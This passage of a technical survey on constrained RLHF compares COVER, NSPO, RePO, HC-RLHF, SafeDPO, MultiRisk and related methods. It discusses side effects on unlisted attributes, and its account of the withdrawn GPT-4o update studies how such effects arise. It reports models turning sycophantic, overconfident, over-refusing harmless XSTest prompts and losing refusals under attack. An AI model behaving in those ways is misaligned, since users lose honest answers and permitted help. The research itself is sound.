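A likely cause is that the multiplier for conciseness rose too slowly. The multipliers started at zero, and the step size was 0.01. At the final shortfall of 0.27, the conciseness multiplier would rise by only 0.0027 per update and take about 370 updates to reach 1.

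### COVER

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, adjusts the weights according to covariance. It keeps a moving average c̄_m of the covariance between each reward and the size of the policy's updates, and compares it with a target c*_m. The weight then changes by

$$\log w_m\leftarrow\log w_m+\eta_w\max\big(0,\;c^*_m-\bar c_m\big)$$

COVER raises a weight while the covariance is below its target and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It responds to a sign of where an attribute is heading, rather than to the attribute's current level as a Lagrange multiplier does. It can therefore act before a score starts to fall, but the developer does not set a target for the score itself.

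On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, setting a covariance target of 0.40 for accuracy raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and reduced its drop from the peak from 0.149 to 0.101, averaged over three runs. The average answer grew from 116 to 189 tokens, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The gain in accuracy was less than half of what was needed to match training on accuracy alone.

The covariance for accuracy was normally between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.40, and COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step until it was 74% of the total. With a target of 0.15, which is within the normal range, COVER did no better than equal weights. Much of the benefit may have come from giving accuracy more weight, and a run with that weight fixed at 74% would help separate this effect from that of adjusting the weight during training.

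The only comparison of this kind was on IFEval, where Lu and Jiang fixed each weight at its average under COVER. COVER followed more instructions than the fixed weights did (0.714 against 0.676) but had a lower helpfulness score (0.729 against 0.764).

COVER also has trouble with sudden declines and larger models. On XSum, a news summarisation dataset, the summaries shrank to about four tokens, and the score for covering the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 reduced the fall in accuracy, but a target of 0.40 made it larger on average than it was with equal weights.

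### Null-space projection

Another approach protects abilities by restricting which parameter changes training can make. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on a safety reward while trying to preserve the models' skills in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Their method, NSPO, needs 1,000 examples that use those skills, but no score for the skills themselves.

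A layer of a language model multiplies its input vectors by a matrix W. Let the columns of K be the layer's inputs when the original model processes the examples. If training changes W by Δ, the layer's outputs on those inputs stay the same as long as ΔK = 0, since

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K=WK$$

To find changes that satisfy this, NSPO calculates the eigenvectors of KKᵀ and keeps those with eigenvalues at or near zero, which give the directions that the inputs barely occupy. It makes these eigenvectors the columns of a matrix Û and multiplies every gradient by ÛÛᵀ before updating W. Training can then change how the layer responds in these directions while leaving its response to the examples almost unchanged.

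On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Qwen's scores on seven tests of general ability stayed the same or improved slightly. Llama's mostly changed by about a point or less, though its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

Niu and colleagues also compared NSPO with ordinary GRPO. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safer but damaged their general abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but made the safety gains much smaller. NSPO largely avoided this trade-off because it restricted only the directions that the examples used.

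The added overhead was small. Each training step took 5 to 8% longer than in GRPO without a KL penalty, but about a fifth less time than in GRPO with one. Peak memory was 72 gigabytes, about 3 more than in GRPO without the penalty.

A mix of examples from general questions, mathematics and code preserved abilities better than examples from any one of these areas. Using more examples also preserved abilities better but left fewer directions for safety training, which made the models less safe. The guarantee that outputs won't change applies only to the sampled inputs, and it is approximate because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice.

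NSPO is better suited to protecting a skill used on prompts unlike those in training than to protecting an attribute of the answers being trained. To protect candour, a developer could supply examples in which users ask about flawed business plans. But if training is also meant to improve answers to such requests, the projection would block many useful changes along with the harmful ones.

### When a sum is enough

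A fixed-weight sum is enough when the scores improve together. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, equal weights raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base's accuracy from 8% to 85% and its clarity from 6% to 100%, so neither needed a threshold. A sum can also work when the developer knows how much of one score is worth giving up for another, or has the resources to train at several weights and reject any policy that loses too much of a protected attribute.

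A threshold helps when the developer knows the lowest acceptable level of an attribute but not the weight that would maintain it. It also helps with attributes such as brevity, which are valuable only up to a point. A sum keeps rewarding shorter answers even after they become useless, while a constraint stops adding pressure for brevity once the average length is within its limit.

The threshold has to be on the attribute at risk, and its multiplier has to rise quickly enough. In the XSum runs, coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps. It would have immediately fallen below a minimum set at its starting level, but with the multiplier starting at zero and a step size of 0.01, a shortfall of 0.12 would add only about 0.001 to coverage's weight per update. Protecting coverage would have required a larger initial multiplier or a much larger step size, and a larger step size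 increases the risk of oscillation.

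## Constraints on averages, single responses and worst cases

A policy can meet a limit on its average cost while some of its responses far exceed that limit. Suppose 95 responses in 100 have a cost of −1 and the other 5 have a cost of +10. The average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero. If these costs are on the scale of Safe RLHF's cost model, annotators would almost certainly label all five high-cost responses unsafe.

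If only the average cost is constrained to be at most zero, making the good responses safer allows more bad ones. When the good responses have a cost of −1, up to 9 in 100 responses can have a cost of +10 without breaking the constraint. When the good ones have a cost of −2, up to 16 can.

Lagrangian training permits this trade because it scores each response by r − λc. Lowering a harmless answer's cost from −5 to −6 raises its score by λ, as much as lowering a harmful answer's cost from +1 to 0. Once the average is within the limit, λ falls, and so does the penalty on the worst responses.

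### Penalising only the unsafe responses

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this trade "safety compensation". They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make the model safer.

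Their own method, RePO, penalises only costs above zero:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c,0)\big]$$

A safe response now counts as zero however safe it is, so it can't offset an unsafe one. In the example above, the penalised average is 0.5 instead of −0.45. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also penalises only the excess, but it averages the costs first, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones.

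RePO treats a response as unsafe if the cost model scores it above zero. It trains the policy on reward alone for safe responses. For unsafe ones, it uses (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), the combined reward and cost advantage that Safe RLHF uses for every response. λ then rises in proportion to the batch's average of max(c, 0), where c is the cost score, up to a cap. That average can't be negative, so λ never falls.

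Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. In the table, the change in reward is relative to the starting model, and a response counts as safe if the cost model gives it a cost of zero or less.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
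| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF's average cost was far below zero, yet 9.4% of its responses had costs above zero. RePO had a similar average cost and less than half as many violations. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the rectified penalty alone, but Safe RLHF's Alpaca model was a public release, so other training settings may also have differed. With Llama, RePO also had a much lower average cost, so a stricter limit on the average might have closed part of the gap.

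RePO showed no measured loss in reward, but the reward scores don't measure how often the trained models refused harmless requests. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe than the cost model did, though the two evaluations used partly different sets of prompts.

### Testing the average before release

Even when the average is the right thing to limit, a developer can only estimate it from a sample. HC-RLHF, the method that Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduced, adds a statistical test. The developer sets aside some prompts, trains a candidate policy on the rest, and scores the candidate's responses to the prompts set aside. With m responses, an average cost of c̄ and a standard deviation of s, the upper bound on the true average is

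$$U=\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

where t is a quantile of Student's t distribution and δ is the accepted risk of error. If U is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the base model.

To make passing more likely, training uses a pessimistic constraint, c̄ + K·s ≤ τ, where τ is the limit. K depends on δ, the batch size and the size of the test set. With the published settings of 64 responses per batch, 4,000 in the test set and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.69. The example with 95 good and 5 bad responses has a standard deviation of 2.4, so the left-hand side is about 1.2 and training would try to lower it.

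The final test is more lenient. In a test set of 1,000 responses with the same proportions, U is about −0.35, so the policy would pass even though 50 of them are badly wrong. The test certifies only the average, so more test data makes this policy more likely to pass.

The algorithm is guaranteed to return a policy whose true average exceeds the limit in at most a fraction δ of runs. This fraction counts runs that return no policy, so when δ is 0.1, more than 10% of the returned policies could still exceed the limit. If training nearly always produced unsafe candidates, few would pass, but most of those that did could be unsafe. A developer who kept retraining until a candidate passed would also lose the guarantee. With δ at 0.1 and ten independent attempts that all produced unsafe candidates, the chance of at least one passing could reach 65%.

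Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model at δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. This agrees with the theory but is a weak check of it, because a true failure rate of 9.5% would still produce no failures in 30 trials about 5% of the time. In single runs with Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF did not meet −9 or −12.

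The gain in safety did not reduce helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. On 100 unfamiliar prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated HC-RLHF more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

The limit is harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on harmfulness rankings. They did not use the safety labels that tie a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. A model can therefore pass a test at a limit of zero with high confidence, even though nobody knows how harmful a response with a cost of zero is.

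### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), from the same University of Massachusetts laboratory, proposes comparing the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. Its method, RAD, requires first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every cost level t

$$\Pr_{\pi}(c\le t)\;\ge\;\Pr_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(c\le t)$$

If we sort each policy's costs from lowest to highest, the new policy's cost must be no higher than the other's at every position. A policy therefore can't make up for higher costs in the worst 5% of cases by lowering costs in the rest.

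Like other constraints set at the reference policy's level, RAD allows a policy to keep the reference's faults. If the reference has the 95 good and 5 bad responses from the example, a policy that also has 5% of its responses at +10 satisfies the constraint.

A dominance constraint can also reject a policy that most developers would prefer. Suppose a new policy has a cost of −0.5 on every response. Its average cost is lower than the reference's, and it has no bad responses. It still fails the constraint at t = −1, because 95% of the reference's responses have a cost of −1 or less and none of the new policy's do.

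RAD can relax this by weighting parts of the distribution differently. If Q(u) is the cost at position u in the sorted order, from 0 to 1, a spectral risk measure is

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,Q(u)\,du$$

with weights w that don't decrease as costs get worse. Equal weights give the ordinary average, −0.45 in the example. Putting all the weight on the worst 5% gives +10.

Sorted costs change abruptly when two responses swap places, which makes them awkward to optimise. RAD uses approximate quantiles and entropic optimal transport, a smoothed way of matching one set of values to another. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* reports that RAD can improve harmlessness over methods that limit the average cost, while remaining competitive in helpfulness. Several versions of RAD, but not all, were also more robust on harmful prompts unlike those in training.

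### Excluding every unsafe response

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the limit on every response that Safe RLHF relaxed to an average, and show that this strict version has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } c(x,y)\le 0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The solution removes the unsafe responses and applies the usual exponential tilt to the rest. It exists if the reference policy can give a safe response, such as a refusal, to every prompt. Removing the unsafe responses requires a divergence of only 0.05 nats if they make up 5% of the reference's responses to a prompt, and 0.69 nats if they make up half.

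SafeDPO trains towards this solution without a reward or cost model, using preference pairs whose answers are labelled safe or unsafe. If the preferred answer is safe, SafeDPO leaves the pair unchanged. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them so that the safe answer is preferred. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair, so the policy gets no direct training signal from prompts that produced only such pairs.

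The loss is the DPO loss with an added margin Δ for pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe answer:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\Delta\right)$$

The margin keeps such a pair from losing its influence on training too early. When the difference between the first two terms reaches 5, the pair has less than 1% of its maximum influence on the update if Δ is 0, but over 99% if Δ is 10. The margin doesn't change the ideal solution, though a margin of 50 made the trained model less helpful.

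With Alpaca-7B on Safe RLHF's data, about 97% of SafeDPO's responses had a cost of zero or less, and GPT-4 judged all of them harmless. The share with a cost of zero or less ranged from 95.5% to 97.9% for models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. A real network never gives a response exactly zero probability, so these models can only approximate the exact solution.

Five annotators also rated responses to 100 of the test questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 0.932 and 0.497. The fine-tuned model they both started from scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. GPT-4, by contrast, rated SafeDPO the most helpful of the methods, and Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gives safer responses higher helpfulness scores.

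### Over-refusal

Many of Safe RLHF's questions ask for something harmful, so lower helpfulness on them may be what the developer wants. XSTest tests harmful and harmless requests separately, with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge the responses and counted partial refusals as refusals.

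| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

On XSTest, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more harmless prompts. Real traffic has a different mix of harmless and unsafe prompts, which can make this tradeoff less favorable. If 10,000 requests included 500 harmless ones like XSTest's and 20 unsafe ones, the same rates would mean about 46 more refusals of harmless requests and about 3 fewer harmful responses.

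Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the hard constraint. But the ideal solution removes only unsafe responses, so it would still allow safe answers to harmless questions. Entanglement is a more direct explanation, because a network that learns to refuse questions about killing people may also refuse similar questions about video games, and the safety labels don't penalize those refusals.

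### Limits on abstention

A developer can instead limit refusals directly and filter out as much harm as that limit allows. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a frozen model and a sequence of filters. Each filter compares a score S_j, such as an estimate of harmfulness, with a threshold λ_j (here a cut-off, not a multiplier). The first score above its threshold triggers that filter's action, which is usually to replace the response with a refusal. A response that passes every filter goes to the user.

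Each action has a cost V_j. If F_j is 1 when filter j acts on a response and 0 otherwise, the constraint on filter j is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_j\,F_j\big]\;\le\;b_j$$

The budget b_j therefore caps the average cost of abstaining at that filter. It doesn't cap the harm in the responses that get through.

MultiRisk sets the thresholds one at a time on a calibration set, making each as strict as its budget allows. It adds one hypothetical response with the highest possible cost to account for the next, unseen request. Later thresholds need further corrections because they depend on the earlier ones.

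Suppose each refusal counts as a loss of 1 and the limit is 2%. With 500 calibration responses, the first filter can remove k of them as long as (k + 1)/501 ≤ 0.02, so it can remove at most 9. If 25 of the 500 are dangerous, at least 16 pass the filter even though the constraint holds.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B's answers to Safe RLHF's questions, with 500 answers for calibration and 500 for testing. Two filters used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and the third used perplexity, which is high when the model assigns its answer a low probability. The penalty for abstaining was the unhelpfulness of a stock refusal, as scored by Safe RLHF's reward model. Over ten random splits, the average penalties stayed close to their limits, and the remaining answers scored better on the main objective than those left by Learn then Test, a more general calibration method.

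One of the harm scores averaged the probabilities for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. An answer that almost certainly concerns weapons but neither of the others would score only about one third. Averaging can therefore hide a serious violation within a single response, as well as across responses. Using the highest of the three probabilities would avoid the problem within a response.

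### What the guarantees cover

These methods offer different guarantees, and some apply only to an ideal solution that training may not reach.

| Method | What it limits | When the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| RePO | Every response's cost | At the exact solution of the constrained problem |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost | With probability at least 1 − δ, if new prompts resemble the test prompts |
| RAD | The distribution of costs, compared with the reference policy's | To the extent that its approximations enforce dominance |
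| SafeDPO | The probability of any response labelled unsafe | At the exact solution, if every prompt has a safe response |
| MultiRisk | Average cost of abstaining at each filter | On average, if calibration data and new requests are exchangeable |

Exchangeable means that the order of the data carries no information, so the new request could just as easily have been one of the calibration requests. An attack that users invent after calibration breaks this assumption. Suppose a policy's average cost is −3 on ordinary prompts and +4 on a certain kind of jailbreak. If jailbreaks make up 5% of the test prompts, the overall average is −2.65. If they later make up half of the requests, the average rises to +0.5, although the policy hasn't changed.

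All five methods also take the auxiliary scores or safety labels as given. If a cost model assigns a negative cost to politely worded dangerous instructions, even a perfectly enforced cost limit on every response will allow them, and training may teach the policy to produce more of them.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, address one source of error in the scores, which is the limited number of preference comparisons. They maximise a main reward while keeping a protected group's average reward above a minimum, and they estimate both rewards from a fixed set of comparisons. If r̂ is the estimate of the protected group's true reward r*, then with high probability

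$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-b(\pi)$$

The allowance b(π) grows when the policy gives responses with features that the comparisons barely cover. With a minimum of 1, an estimate of 1.3 and an allowance of 0.2, the policy meets the minimum with 0.1 to spare, since 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1.

This guarantee still concerns an average. Latham and Moharrami state that it doesn't necessarily hold for every individual prompt or response, or when the distribution of prompts changes. Setting an absolute minimum also requires a fixed zero point, which comparisons alone don't provide.

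The allowance can be very large. In the basic version of the bound, widening the permitted range of rewards from ±1 to ±5 makes the main error term about 2,300 times larger, and offsetting that increase would take about 5 million times as many comparisons. Latham and Moharrami also give a refined version of the bound.

Both versions assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A fixed neural network can supply those features, but the bound doesn't automatically apply when developers train the whole network as a reward model, as they usually do. If the features leave out something the protected group cares about, collecting more comparisons may not remove the resulting error.

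## What constraints do to attributes nobody listed

Even a perfectly enforced constraint applies only to the attribute its score measures. In the idealised problem, a constraint on attribute A changes each response's reward by an amount that depends only on A, so responses to the same prompt with the same value of A keep the same odds relative to one another. The constraint can therefore move an unlisted attribute u on that prompt only if u tends to be higher or lower in responses with more A. In a real network, entanglement can also move u, because updates that enforce the constraint on some prompts change answers to others.

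### Estimating the side effect

When the KL penalty is strong, the side effect on an attribute's average is approximately the attribute's covariance with the reward, divided by β. Shapira and colleagues prove this covariance rule. The calculation below starts from it, covers a single prompt, and does not come from a published paper.

Suppose the reward would raise A, and a constraint holds A at its original average. Training then uses the reward r − λA, and λ must make A's covariance with this new reward zero:

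$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,\,r-\lambda A)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,r)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}$$

The unlisted attribute moves by its own covariance with r − λA, divided by β:

$$\Delta u\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(u,r)-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,A)\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,r)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}\right]$$

All of these variances and covariances describe the reference policy's responses to the prompt.

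Let A be length, and suppose u and A each have variance 1, with Cov(A, r) = 0.5 and Cov(u, r) = 0.1. The table gives the change in u, multiplied by β.

| Cov(u, A) | What u might be | Length free to rise | Length held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | Overconfidence, if longer answers hedge more | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | A quality unrelated to length | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +0.2 | A quality slightly more common in long answers | 0.1 | 0 |
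| +0.4 | Repetition, if longer answers repeat themselves | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Holding length fixed triples the rise in overconfidence but makes repetition fall instead of rise. Without the constraint, two effects on overconfidence partly cancel. Among answers of equal length, confident ones get higher reward, which raises overconfidence by 0.3/β. Longer answers also get higher reward, and because they hedge more, this lowers overconfidence by 0.2/β. The constraint stops answers from getting longer, which removes the second effect, so overconfidence rises by 0.3/β instead of 0.1/β.

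In standard deviations, the side effect is as large as the correlation between u and A times the shift in A that the constraint prevented. A slack constraint therefore has no side effect, but one that prevents a large shift can move other attributes a lot.

If one multiplier covers many prompts, the formula still works if each variance and covariance is averaged over the prompts. The average can hide a rise in u on some prompts and a fall on others. The estimate also becomes less accurate as training continues, because the covariances change with the policy and, as Lu and Jiang point out, can change sign.

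### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The closest measured case also involves length and confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
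| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

AUROC here is the chance that the model's stated confidence is higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and there was no statistically significant change in measured sycophancy.

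Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the changes. This fits the cancellation in the length example, where a reward can give confident answers higher scores than hedged ones of equal length and still have little overall effect on confidence. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models give higher scores to the confident tone that remains. But some of the accuracy may have been lost because the model had less room to work towards an answer. The training prompts came from another data set, UltraFeedback, so entanglement must also have carried the change to TriviaQA.

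The penalty had a fixed weight and no threshold. In the idealised problem, a constraint whose multiplier settled at 8 would produce the same policy, so constrained training carries the same risk. A looser limit on length would need a smaller multiplier and should have a smaller side effect.

Constraining one attribute may not noticeably change another, even when the two are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. This suggests that a length penalty could increase sycophancy, but the GRPO runs showed no reliable increase. This may be because the two tests measured different kinds of sycophancy on different prompts.

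Side effects like these are easy to miss when developers check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that four training set-ups can give identical results on every such test and still produce very different policies. The set-ups share the same reward, length correction and test responses, and differ only in the reference policy. The correction works as intended in the first, improves quality but also shifts an unwanted attribute in the second, shifts that attribute without improving quality in the third, and only lowers quality in the fourth. Developers could not tell the set-ups apart even if they knew the true quality of every test response, because the trained policies give different responses from the ones in the test.

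Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, according to the original papers or their own re-evaluation. Twelve others improved quality on the trained policy's own outputs, but their papers did not report enough about other attributes to rule out a side effect. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality on those outputs. The lack of reported side effects is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

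### Other measured side effects

SafeDPO's extra refusals on XSTest are a more direct example from constrained training, because refusing harmless requests was an unlisted attribute there.

Editing or steering finished models can also reveal entanglement between attributes, but it is less informative about reinforcement learning. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried to reduce one social bias at a time in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used four methods, including editing weights, instructing the model to avoid the bias, and removing the direction associated with it from the model's activations. They measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to an anti-stereotyped one for gender, race, religion and profession.

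The methods sometimes reduced the targeted bias, but they often worsened other biases or made the model less coherent. The religion test had only 78 examples, so one model's score had a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The pattern across ten models is stronger evidence than any single change.

Truthfulness and refusal can also conflict. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct give false answers and used it to get a direction in the model's activations. They then steered the model in the opposite direction and tested it on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

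| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Successful attacks, AdvBench | Successful attacks, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The smallest gain in truthfulness did little damage to refusal, but larger gains nearly destroyed it. An estimate based on small gains would have badly understated the damage from larger ones. The researchers trace the conflict to attention heads (components that pass information between words) that influence both behaviours.

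Side effects can also be helpful. In the experiment on risky financial data, steering the misaligned Llama model towards honesty roughly halved its rate of misaligned answers.

### When every omitted attribute gets worse

Under the covariance formula, an unlisted attribute can improve, get worse or stay the same. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion by assuming that attributes compete for limited resources.

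In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Every attribute uses up some of a shared resource and has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot an objective that covers only J < L of the attributes, and the robot improves that objective as far as the resource allows.

If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and spend the freed resource on one in its objective. Under a further theorem, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's total utility below any chosen level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that an extreme change in any direction is either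 impossible or undesirable. This assumption holds, for example, when returns from each attribute diminish towards zero, the effects of different attributes on utility are added together, and each extra unit uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, so utility starts at 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, utility can rise to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

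Adding a constraint to this example can shift the damage from diversity to well-being. Suppose revenue and engagement have each reached 6, which leaves 28 units of the resource. If diversity and well-being share these equally, each stays at 3.7. If a constraint holds diversity at 5, well-being can be at most 1.7. At full optimisation, well-being falls to zero with or without the constraint, but total utility is higher with it, at 17.2 instead of 14.1.

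Language models fit some of these assumptions better than others. The assumption that the objective is incomplete is reasonable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* compares the problem to contracts that can't cover every situation, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) uses the same comparison to argue that nobody can fully specify what a language model should do. Some attributes also compete for resources. In a reply with a strict word limit, for example, more encouragement leaves less room for warnings.

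But many attributes don't compete with the reward. A candid answer can be as well spelled as a flattering one, and Lu and Jiang's equal-weight training on grade-school mathematics improved both accuracy and clarity. Under the covariance rule, an attribute independent of the reward on a given prompt doesn't drift on that prompt, while in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model every omitted attribute eventually reaches its minimum. Language model training also stops after a limited number of steps, usually has a KL penalty, and often concerns attributes measured as rates, which can't fall below zero. Their theorem is therefore a good reason to look for attributes that compete with the reward, but not to expect every unlisted attribute to collapse.

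*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion in a different model. However small the misspecification, some objective satisfies the conditions for a proxy but leads to catastrophe. The objective in the proof is artificial, though, and the paper predicts that the most natural proxies will be well aligned if those conditions are strong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss disappears if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, since any gain in its objective is then a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Their other remedy is to update the objective as circumstances change, so that it covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the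 most valuable to improve until they pass 5. Diversity and well-being then become more valuable to improve and should replace them in the objective.

Updating works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. Without the first condition, the robot could destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

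### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how an attribute can depend on the balance between rewards. The update weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and OpenAI described no explicit constraint that could have done so instead.

The update combined several changes, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI thinks they may have increased sycophancy only in combination. The covariance rule shows how that can happen. Suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.10 with the original reward, and each of three changes adds 0.04. Any one change raises the total only to −0.06, so sycophancy still falls, but all three together raise it to +0.02, so sycophancy rises. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI published no such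 measurements.

The update did well on most of the tests before release:

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testing | Informal conversations with the model | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

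The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, flattery improves both the training score and the test result. The safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm caused by malicious users, which is a different problem from flattering ordinary users.

OpenAI's researchers were already studying related behaviour, including emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process. The expert testers came closest to spotting the problem, though some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody had asked them to test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users in the test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

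After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons it might block a launch. The company had already recognised sycophancy as a risk but committed to measuring it before release only after it had caused a problem.

### Whether a few broad attributes are enough

A developer might respond that nobody needs to list hundreds of narrow attributes, because a few broad ones, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, might cover most of them. For example, a constraint on honesty could protect candour even if nobody listed it.

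The partial-covariance formula gives a way to estimate this protection. Suppose constraints hold several listed attributes at their original averages. We can split an unlisted attribute into the part that the listed ones predict in a linear regression and a remainder e that they don't predict. The constraints hold the predicted part fixed, so under weak optimisation the drift is

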